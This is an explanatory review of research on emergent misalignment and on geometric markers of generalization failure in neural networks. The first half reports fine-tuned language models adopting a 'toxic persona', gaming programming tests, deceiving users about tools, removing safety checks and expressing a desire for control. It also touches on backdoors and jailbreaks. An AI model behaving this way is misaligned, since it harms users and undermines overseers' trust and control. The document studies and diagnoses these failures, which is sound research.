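Models that share a misalignment direction may still use different parts to produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined this in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, fine-tuned on Turner and colleagues' three datasets. They computed a misalignment direction for each copy from 50 pairs of answers. They patched the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the direction at layer 23.

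For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir listed the five most influential of the 368 candidate heads in the earlier layers. Three heads appeared on all three lists, an overlap that would almost never happen by chance. They then ran the reverse test, replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with what those heads produce in the original model. The table gives the share of answers judged both misaligned and coherent.

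| Fine-tuned on | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between copies. In the finance copy, head outputs from the sports copy had about the same effect as the finance copy's own, while those from the medical copy recovered only 59% of that effect.

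These results come from nine test questions with 16 answers each, and the answer pairs that defined all three directions came from the medical copy. The three copies also started from identical weights. Fine-tuning changed the same heads in all three, which suggests that these heads were already well placed to influence this behaviour, but does not show that a different model would use corresponding heads.

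### Persona features

Finding a direction by subtraction doesn't show what it represents, so Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary text from pretraining, the first and longest stage of the model's training. Using the 44 test questions, they compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered with each of these features and counted it as relevant if adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better, in both cases without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

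Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest is most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) that tell the model to play a character. Steering towards it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, where a persona is a character with consistent traits. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, including one active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

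The team's explanation starts with pretraining, where the model learns to continue text by many kinds of authors and characters, some of them malicious. Such a character is more likely than a helpful assistant to write an insecure program or give dangerous medical advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers can therefore reduce the loss by making the character more active, which also leads the model to show the character's other habits.

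Two findings from reinforcement learning fit this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers, and misalignment appeared again. A reward is one number per answer and carries far less information than a written example, so this result suggests that malice was easy to specify because the model already had a representation of it. Some of the resulting models also mentioned a persona in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for correct advice did so far less often.

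*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partially replicates the GPT-4o result in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning these models on bad medical advice and similar data strengthened features for villains and for gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own judgement).

### Early warning and repair

If fine-tuning makes a malicious persona more active, measuring the activation of that persona's feature might reveal misalignment that test questions miss. Among the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they had chosen the feature using nine of the same misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice were a fairer test because they were not used to choose the feature.

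Models trained on data with only 5% bad examples had a misalignment score of 0%, but the feature was already substantially more active in them than in models trained on clean data. Models trained on larger shares of bad data became misaligned. The feature therefore became more active at a smaller share of bad data than it took to produce misaligned answers to the test questions, though nobody showed that the 5% models would ever have done harm.

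The other was a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The answers in these examples cheated on programming tests, for instance by modifying or skipping them. The model passed the main evaluation, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a control model. In this case, the feature's activity did correspond to bad behaviour that the main evaluation had missed. In further tests, the model was more likely to deceive users about tools it could not access and to remove safety checks that got in the way of an objective.

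Wang and colleagues had found the features using test questions known to bring out the misbehaviour. An auditor would not have such questions for an unforeseen failure. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prompts from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most. A person reading the list might well have noticed them, but testing whether a feature causes harm still requires some idea of what harm to look for.

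The persona explanation also suggests that repair should be easy if the helpful assistant persona is still available. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so training on an unrelated subject mostly suppressed the broad misbehaviour but left more of the narrow habit.

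In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of aligned examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, models could still go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. It is unclear whether differences in length affect Wang and colleagues' repair, since they used different models and data.

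### Neurons before and after fine-tuning

An autoencoder trained on the original model can show that an existing feature has become more active, but it has no separate feature for anything new that fine-tuning creates. Its results could therefore make fine-tuning appear to reuse existing features more than it does. Neurons avoid this problem because the model has the same neurons before and after fine-tuning, so one can compare the inputs that activate a neuron, and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, in both versions.

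In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied models with emergent misalignment and two other kinds of planted behaviour. These were backdoors, in which a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden behaviour, and subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. On this view, the bad examples mostly change when and how strongly neurons fire, while what each neuron adds to the output stays recognisable.

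*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) is loosely consistent with this. It sorted a model's neurons into types before and after fine-tuning for reasoning, and about 3% were specific to reasoning in each version. But similar percentages do not show that the same neurons kept the same roles.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) seems to contradict the idea of reuse, but the two are compatible if fine-tuning recruits a different set of neurons, each of which keeps its old function. The paper identified the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in two small models, before and after each model was trained as an assistant. Only 8–29% of the neurons were the same, which the paper interprets as fine-tuning replacing the circuit. However, a neuron can drop out of the top 200 for a task without changing what it does. Turning a base model into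 an assistant is also a much larger change than training on 6,000 examples of bad advice.

### Training as a choice among existing behaviours

This supports the hypothesis that training can change which existing behaviour a model expresses, instead of building a new one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a small mathematical model and then built language models that behave accordingly.

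A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer y to a prompt x. Suppose the model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies π₁, π₂ and so on:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1. To keep them that way during training, Barzdukas and colleagues compute them from unrestricted numbers η₁, η₂ and so on:

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + …)

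Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks. The mixture as a whole then earns R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. Reinforcement learning moves each η in the direction that increases R, and differentiating gives the update rule

rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy gains weight if it earns more than the current average and loses weight if it earns less. Only rewards on the training tasks enter the formula, so a policy's behaviour elsewhere doesn't affect whether training favours it.

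Take two policies, Alice and Bob, and two sets of tasks, A and B. Alice gets 60% of the A tasks right and refuses all B tasks, while Bob does the reverse. Both start with a weight of 0.5, and training uses only A tasks, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Alice's average reward is 0.6, Bob's is 0 and the mixture's is 0.3. Alice's η therefore changes at the rate 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's at 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15. After one step of size 1, Alice's weight is

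exp(0.15) / (exp(0.15) + exp(−0.15)) ≈ 0.57

Repeating the calculation gives the following values:

| Training steps | Alice's weight | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Accuracy on B collapses although no B task ever appears in training and neither policy has changed.

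Barzdukas and colleagues then built this situation in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. Each task was a multiple-choice question from a standard school-level test, preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The same questions appeared under both labels. The team fine-tuned the model on 1,500 example answers, half beginning "I am Alice" and half "I am Bob". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time and usually behaved as that character had in the examples.

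In the next stage, the team used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model started to begin nearly every answer as Alice. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same for both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on B instead had the opposite result, and the model mostly answered as Bob.

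Accuracy on A did not double as in the calculation, because the team tested the model by always taking its most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances in the initial mixture. In preliminary runs, the team sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, and accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern held for other models with up to 27 billion weights, and when two tests, one of reading comprehension and one of general questions, replaced the artificial labels. In another variant, the policies had no names but reasoned in different languages, English and Chinese. The selection was slightly less consistent, and a model trained under label B occasionally reverted to English under label A.

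These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select a policy in a real language model roughly as the formula predicts. They do not show that emergent misalignment works this way, because the team put the two policies into the model beforehand. In GPT-4o, nobody knows how many such policies there are, what weights they have, or whether they stay fixed during training as the formula assumes. The autoencoder and neuron results provide some evidence that suitable policies exist, and this evidence is stronger because steering the original GPT-4o with one feature is enough to make it act like the villain.

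The formula also applies to training with rewards, whereas most studies of emergent misalignment train on written examples. The same mixture behaves similarly when trained on examples, because a policy gains weight if it assigns them a higher probability than the mixture as a whole does. This restates Wang and colleagues' argument about malicious characters.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent distinct personas. Models trained on insecure code gave ratings clustered near the top of the scale, whereas the original models gave more structured answers even when playing toxic characters. A model trained on secure code did not show this clustering. If emergent misalignment only made an existing villain persona dominant, the fine-tuned model should answer more like an original model playing a villain. Perhaps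 fine-tuning does select a persona but pushes it further than pretraining did, much as excessive steering makes a model incoherent.

### Why the broad behaviour wins

The selection hypothesis does not yet explain why a model learns "behave badly" when "write insecure code and otherwise behave well" also fits the examples. The update rule suggests that the difference could come from the policies' starting weights. If two policies earn the same reward, they have the same value of rᵢ − R, and the one with the larger starting weight grows faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio between their weights keeps increasing. Suppose a generally malicious policy starts with a weight of 0.02 and a policy that is malicious only about code starts with 0.001. The broad policy's η then initially rises 20 times as fast. Such a difference in starting weights is plausible, because pretraining text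 probably contains many more generally malicious characters than authors who are malicious only when programming, but nobody has measured it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for the narrow solution by fine-tuning models on one narrow dataset with many different learning schedules. None of the runs that fitted the training data equally well or better was clearly more aligned on other subjects, so the narrow solution is at least hard to reach by ordinary means. But a search over learning schedules covers only a small part of what training could do, and adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects would favour the narrow rule more directly.

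A geometric explanation comes from Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Because feature directions overlap slightly under superposition, a change to one feature also affects its neighbours. Suppose fine-tuning shifts an activation by a distance d along the direction of a feature such as "risky advice". The activation then also moves along the direction of a harmful feature by

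d × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At right angles there is no effect. At 60 degrees, half of the shift carries over, although no training example called for it. Broad misbehaviour would then be a side effect of where the features lie, and data should be more dangerous the closer its features are to harmful ones.

Minegishi and colleagues tested this in five open models with between 2 and 27 billion weights. They found that features tied to data that causes misalignment were closer to features for harmful behaviour than features tied to data that does not cause it. The pattern also held for advice on health, careers and law. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random and more than removing examples chosen by a language model.

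The filtering result makes the explanation more than an after-the-fact story, because the geometry identified harmful examples that a model reading the text missed. However, about two thirds of the misalignment remained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that the evaluation used only eight questions and a language model as judge, and that the team did not report how many answers it sampled. The distances between features also need an explanation. Features may lie close together because the same kinds of people write both reckless advice and malicious remarks, in which case the geometry is how a model stores the connection that the persona account describes. This closeness would not require the network to be short of space, so Cammarata's doubts about superposition count less against this version of the explanation.

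Zhang and colleagues found a related overlap without using features. They measured how fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on prompts like those in the training data and on the unrelated test questions, and found that the two sets of shifts were moderately to highly similar. The shifts were more alike where the original activations for the two kinds of prompt already occupied similar parts of the space, at least at the last token of the prompt. This fits the idea that a narrow change spreads along connections that existed before fine-tuning, though the measurement does not show what those connections represent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still describes why narrow data generalises so broadly as an open question.

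### What a single direction leaves out

Fine-tuned models misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, whereas those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour. A shared direction may therefore capture what these models have in common but be of little use for predicting what a particular model will do.

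Fine-tuning also suppresses some features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined those whose activity fell most in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. Many were related to answering questions and giving advice. The one that fell most is normally very active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

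Adding back many of the assistant features repairs a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original GPT-4o does little to make it misaligned. Persona features work in both directions, since adding them to the original model makes it misaligned and subtracting them from a misaligned model repairs it. OpenAI therefore regards the persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. A vector calculated as the difference between average activations mixes the two, so researchers can't use it to tell which part of the change causes the misalignment.

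*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had already suggested that safe behaviour in many domains depends on shared directions, which narrow fine-tuning weakens or reverses. If "safe behaviour" means refusing harmful requests, this view has difficulty explaining the results from the version of GPT-4o without safety training. The results are easier to explain if the shared directions support the behaviour of a helpful assistant in general, because that model had also learned to be an assistant.

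At least one useful direction seems to survive the fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model with 70 billion weights whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty vector taken from the original model raised that score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, well above its original level. But the misaligned rate fell only to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively, which suggests that reduced honesty was only part of the problem.

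A direction also does not explain why the same model is harmful on one question and harmless on the next. Zhang and colleagues could predict a model's alignment score on individual questions from the activations those questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning, even when they took the activations from the version that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Much of the variation between questions therefore depends on how the model already represented them. This could be more useful to a developer than the direction, since it might indicate in advance which questions to test.

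Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers may include differences in style or content. Even after they replaced the five heads that contributed most to this direction, between 11% and 23% of the answers were still misaligned, so other parts of the model must produce those answers. It is also not yet clear how the heads come to respond to a harmless question as they would to a request to play a villain.

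## Using the shape of representations to forecast failure

Researchers need some idea of the behaviour they are looking for to find a persona feature or a head that tracks bracket violations. They can measure the overall shape of a network's representations without knowing what behaviour to look for. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compare such measurements with cholesterol levels, which doctors linked to heart disease well before they understood the biology in detail. The team tested whether they could predict how well an image classifier's representations would work for new classes of image, using only measurements from familiar classes.

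### The shape of a class

The second-to-last layer of an image classifier turns each image into a vector. The last layer uses flat boundaries to divide the space of these vectors into one region per class. The cloud of vectors for a class is called an object manifold. Two object manifolds are linearly separable if a flat boundary fits between them.

To measure how easy the classes are to separate, Chou and colleagues ask whether a flat boundary could still separate the manifolds after they are projected onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. Compact manifolds that lie far apart stay separable in very few dimensions, while sprawling ones soon overlap. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes stay separable at least half the time, so a lower N_crit means the classes are easier to tell apart.

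A framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) breaks this number down:

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of independent directions in which images of the same class differ. R, the effective radius, is the size of those differences relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin. D, R and Ψ all give more weight to the points that matter most for placing a boundary, so a dog image whose vector lies near those of cats counts more than a typical dog image.

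Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when training has shrunk a class without making it easier to separate. Without Ψ, N_crit would fall to 0 as every class shrank to a single point, because R would approach 0 and 1/R² would grow without limit. Telling points apart still takes some neurons, so Ψ must approach 0 as well.

For a worked value, take two classes in a network with D = 11.06 and Ψ = 0.933, and suppose that R is 1. Then

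N_crit = (2 × 11.06) / (0.933 × 2) ≈ 11.9

Another version of the same network has D = 8.60 and Ψ = 0.909. With the same R, its N_crit is about 9.5, so it would need fewer neurons to separate its classes. The D and Ψ values come from two networks that Chou and colleagues tested. The second version is indeed more accurate on the classes it was trained on, but less accurate on most others.

### Ten familiar classes and a hundred new ones

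Chou and colleagues began with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks of several designs, including ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, some at several depths. They used two training algorithms, SGD and AdamW, and for each design and algorithm they tried four learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights), four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, and between 88% and 95% of the test images.

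The team then froze each network and removed its last layer. They trained a new linear classifier, or linear probe, on the vectors the network produced for pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes. The network's transfer score is the probe's accuracy on held-back pictures. In some experiments, they used shrunken ImageNet pictures instead of CIFAR-100.

Poor transfer is a different kind of failure from an agent running past a coin. The probe learns from labelled examples of the new classes, so its accuracy reflects how much useful information the representation has kept in an accessible form. The rule the original classifier would follow on unfamiliar inputs can't be inferred from that accuracy, because a network could keep information about shape and still classify by colour.

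Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 had very different transfer scores. Lower effective dimension and utility, measured only on CIFAR-10, correlated strongly with worse transfer. This pattern held across designs, depths and training algorithms, and when the new classes came from ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, the confidence of the network's answers and simple statistics such as the share of inactive neurons were weaker or less consistent predictors. The geometric measures also predicted transfer when computed on the training images, so the forecast does not require held-out data.

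A simpler measure of dimension, the participation ratio, was also a strong predictor. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a class along its principal directions, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

A class that varies equally in ten directions scores 10, and one that varies almost entirely in one direction scores close to 1. This measure ignores where the other classes are, so much of the forecast may come simply from how many directions each class varies in.

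### Why compression can hurt transfer

A network that only has to tell cats from trucks gains nothing by representing fur length or ear shape. Training can therefore move all cats towards the same vector, which leaves more room between cats and trucks. But separating Persian cats from Siamese cats later requires the differences that training removed. If all cats end up with exactly the same vector, a probe trained on those vectors can't separate the two breeds any better than guessing.

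The extreme form of this is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the variation within each class in the last hidden layer shrinks towards zero. Chou and colleagues measure it with

NC1 = (1/P) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where Σ_W describes the variation within classes, Σ_B the variation between class centres, and † a type of matrix inverse. In one dimension, this is just the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by the number of classes. With two classes, a variance of 2 within them and 10 between them gives 0.1. If training reduces the variance within classes to 0.2, NC1 falls to 0.01. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, NC1 predicted transfer less consistently than effective dimension and utility did.

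Chou and colleagues review earlier research on compression, which has mixed results. Networks with low-dimensional final representations tend to do better on ordinary tests. Galanti and colleagues (2022) found that collapse can carry over to new classes if a network has trained on enough classes with many examples of each. Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that encouraging networks to learn more varied features improved their results on unfamiliar data. These findings are compatible if the harm from compression depends on what training removes. A network trained on ten classes can discard many distinctions that a new task might need, while one trained on thousands has to keep most of them.

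A low dimension may even help when new inputs have the same simple structure as the old ones. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network with a narrow middle layer that learned to represent dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules, and generalised to systems it had not been trained on. Presumably a few numbers were enough to describe the new systems too, so the narrow layer discarded little important information.

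High dimension is not good in itself either. An untrained network has not yet learned to ignore anything, so it spreads each class over many dimensions, yet it generalises poorly. Chou and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to trained networks with similar accuracy on familiar classes. This leaves developers with no safe value of D for checking a single network, and they can use the markers only to compare similar networks.

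Chou and colleagues also suggest that low dimension and low utility are signs that a network has learned a shortcut, since a network that recognises cows by the grass around them may rely on few features. This is plausible, but they did not test it by planting a known shortcut. A network can also use a shortcut while retaining the other information, as Marks and colleagues' gender-biased classifier did.

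### Choosing between two published sets of weights

PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets of trained weights, v1 and v2, for many image classifiers. Most people would choose the v2 weights because they are more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues compared the two sets for 20 classifier designs. They favoured a set only if its effective dimension and its utility on ImageNet were both higher, each by more than the combined standard errors, and otherwise gave no verdict. The measurement needs little data, as they sampled 50 pictures from each of two classes and repeated this 100 times.

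They then trained linear probes on nine other image collections. The results for RegNet_Y 1.6GF, the network from the worked example, show how misleading ImageNet accuracy can be:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Effective utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| **Accuracy on ImageNet** | 77.95% | 80.88% |
| Pets | 92.30% | 93.13% |
| Flowers | 87.46% | 79.46% |
| Food | 73.64% | 69.61% |
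| Wild species | 40.26% | 31.87% |
| Scenes | 44.72% | 43.67% |
| Cars | 53.89% | 40.58% |
| Textures | 69.17% | 65.11% |
| Aircraft | 42.75% | 25.86% |
| Skin lesions | 80.49% | 77.56% |

The v2 weights score 2.9 points higher than v1 on ImageNet, but 13.3 points lower on cars and 16.9 points lower on aircraft. Of the nine collections, v2 does better only on pets, perhaps because ImageNet contains many breeds of dog. The markers indicated that v1 would do better, which was correct for the other eight.

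### How much the markers add

Chou and colleagues report that the markers picked the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%) across all the designs with a verdict, and they give 37.22% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. These percentages do not seem to cover the same comparisons. The team mentions verdicts on 15 designs, but their detailed results list 14, and 14 designs times nine collections is 126. In contrast, 37.22% corresponds to 67 of 180, and 180 is the number of comparisons for all 20 designs.

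Recounting from the published accuracies for the same 14 designs compares the strategies more fairly. One of the 126 comparisons is a tie, which counts here as a miss for every strategy.

| Strategy | Correct out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the markers | 92 | 73.0% |
| Always choose v1, the less accurate weights | 85 | 67.5% |
| Always choose v2, the more accurate weights | 40 | 31.7% |

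On these designs, ImageNet accuracy is an even worse guide than the reported figure suggests. But always choosing the less accurate v1 weights would have worked almost as well as measuring the geometry. The markers favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 designs, so the whole difference of seven comparisons comes from the other design, a Wide ResNet. Its v2 weights had the higher dimension and utility, and they transferred better to eight of the nine collections. This result supports the markers, but it is a single case.

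The designs without a verdict also provide some support. If ImageNet accuracy was right in 67 of all 180 comparisons and in 40 of these 126, it was right in 27 of the other 54, exactly half. So the markers produced a verdict mainly where choosing by accuracy would have been a mistake, and none where accuracy did no better or worse than chance.

The 126 comparisons are far from independent, because each of the 14 designs contributes nine. The markers were right in 58 of 72 comparisons (81%) for the eight designs from one family, RegNet, and in 34 of 54 (63%) for the other six. The v2 weights often come from similar changes in training, such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming fully certain of its answers. If the same change compresses the classes and harms transfer, knowing how someone trained the network could be as useful as measuring its geometry. Li and colleagues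 checked for this in the bracket networks by comparing their attention-based marker with the training settings, but Chou and colleagues report no such check.

The markers also lead to the same prediction for every new task, although the better choice depends on the task. These predictions were right for all 14 designs on food, but for only seven on scenes and four on pets.

There is also no strong evidence that effective dimension and utility are the best pair to measure. NC1, the participation ratio and other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, identified the better weights between 62% and 76% of the time. Each was scored on its own set of designs, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, they are stronger evidence that compression matters than they are for any particular measure of it.

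The results for the largest vision transformers cast the most doubt on whether these markers work for modern models. For the two largest, ViT-L and ViT-H, the markers predicted that the v1 weights would generalise better than v2, but this was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons. The ViT-H v2 weights had a lower effective dimension than v1 (8.32 against 9.89), yet they were 10 points better on wild species and 8 points better on aircraft.

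These pairs were trained differently from the others. The labels of the v1 weights indicate that PyTorch's developers kept an already trained network fixed and trained only a new linear classifier on ImageNet, while for v2 they also fine-tuned the network itself. Perhaps fine-tuning on a thousand classes taught these large networks distinctions useful elsewhere, even as it compressed each class. But the smaller ViT-B was trained in the same two ways, and the markers were right in seven of its nine comparisons. Size could be part of the reason, but three networks are too few to tell.

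The choice of weights also matters less to someone who can retrain the whole network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars, v1 and v2 reached similar final accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

### Corrupted images

The markers do not forecast how well a network classifies corrupted versions of familiar images. Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with added noise, fog, altered contrast and other corruptions. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though it did not always work. The geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption.

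This makes sense if compression harms transfer by removing distinctions within a class, which a new task may need. Recognising a cat in fog is still the original task, so the network uses its original class boundaries. It misclassifies the cat if the fog pushes the picture's vector across one of them, and the shape of the manifold for clear pictures may contain little information about whether that will happen.

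Ordinary accuracy was a useful predictor in Chou and colleagues' experiments, where it varied by several points. D'Amour and colleagues found that it barely predicts which training runs do well on altered photographs, but their runs all had almost the same ordinary accuracy, so it had less chance to be informative. Either way, a developer has to know which kind of change to expect before choosing a marker.

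### Comparing decisions on training and test images

Another approach measures how far a network's use of evidence changes between training and test images. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, look at how much each channel of a convolutional network contributes to the score for the correct class. For channel k, the contribution is

p_k = (average slope of the class score with respect to channel k) × (average activation of channel k)

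The contributions of all the channels form a vector p, which Deng and colleagues call the image's decision pattern. They compare it with p̄, the average pattern for training images of the same class:

Decision Pattern Shift = 1 − cos(p, p̄)

Suppose there are two channels and the average pattern is (0.8, 0.6). A test image with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with the average, and therefore a shift of 0.04. An image with the pattern (0, 1), which uses only the second channel, has a shift of 0.4.

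Deng and colleagues tested several convolutional architectures on three image datasets. Each image's shift correlated with how far its loss exceeded the average training loss for its class, with coefficients of at least 0.78. In one experiment, they gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, and the correlation fell from 0.930 to 0.855 because wrong labels make the average pattern for a class a less reliable reference.

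Part of this correlation follows from the definition. The contributions add up to approximately the score for the correct class, so an image with little evidence for that class tends to have both an unusual pattern and a high loss. The cosine ignores vector length, however, so an image with the usual pattern at half strength has a shift of 0 but a lower score. The measurement also requires labelled test images, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. It is therefore a way to diagnose a failure, whereas Chou and colleagues' markers are meant to forecast one.

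These shifts can reveal more about a failure than an error count does. Deng and colleagues plotted them for all the test images of a VGG16 network in several situations. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the shifts grew as the accuracy loss rose from about 25% with snow to about 70% with altered contrast. On STL-10, a different collection of similar objects, the shifts hardly changed, and accuracy fell by less than 20%.

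The team also trained a network on handwritten digits whose colours were strongly correlated with the right answers, then gave it digits in random colours. This time the shifts formed several separate peaks. Deng and colleagues think this happened because the network had learned a different pattern for each colour. Several peaks could therefore alert someone to a shortcut even if they did not suspect colour. So far, the evidence for this comes from a single network with a very obvious shortcut.

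Signals that need no labels at test time would be more useful for monitoring a deployed network. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) treats the activations at each stage of a ResNet-50 as a signal and measures how much its frequencies change from one stage to the next. On CIFAR-10, this "spectral drift" averaged 6.99 for images the network got wrong and 6.86 for those it got right, a difference of 1.9%.

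With 10,000 images, the difference is statistically significant, but the effect size is only 0.16 standard deviations. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen error would have higher drift than a randomly chosen correct prediction only about 55% of the time. Arunan also trained a detector that combined frequencies with other features of the activations. Its scores with three random seeds were 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, where 50% is chance. Removing the component that analyses these frequencies raised the first score to 95.8%, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. Spectral drift is therefore a real but very weak sign of error, and the detector's high scores are not good evidence for it.

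### Steering along a curve

A single number such as effective dimension leaves out most of a manifold's shape. Researchers at the company Goodfire have studied particular shapes in more detail. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, they argue that many concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces in activation space. They write that fully understanding representations and computations would reveal exactly when models will fail. This is still an ambition, and most of the results so far concern how to describe and steer representations.

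The simplest example is the days of the week. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations in layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and they fitted a smooth curve through them.

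The model's output probabilities also form a loop. When the answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when the researchers measured distances between activations in a straight line. For people's ages, which lie on an open curve, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line from a start h₀ to an end h₁:

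h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

On a circle with a radius of 1, Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a turn apart, or about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only cos(77°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, far from the activations for any day. Wurgaft and colleagues instead moved the activation along the fitted curve, so it passed through Tuesday and Wednesday.

When steered along the curve, the model's output shifted smoothly from one day to the next. With straight-line steering, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to words that are not days. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs from straight-line steering were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those from steering along the curve.

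The reverse test also worked, though less cleanly. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output move naturally from one day to the next, without using the fitted curve in the search. The resulting paths matched the curve with a score of 0.77 for weekdays, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the scores were 0.47 and 0.24.

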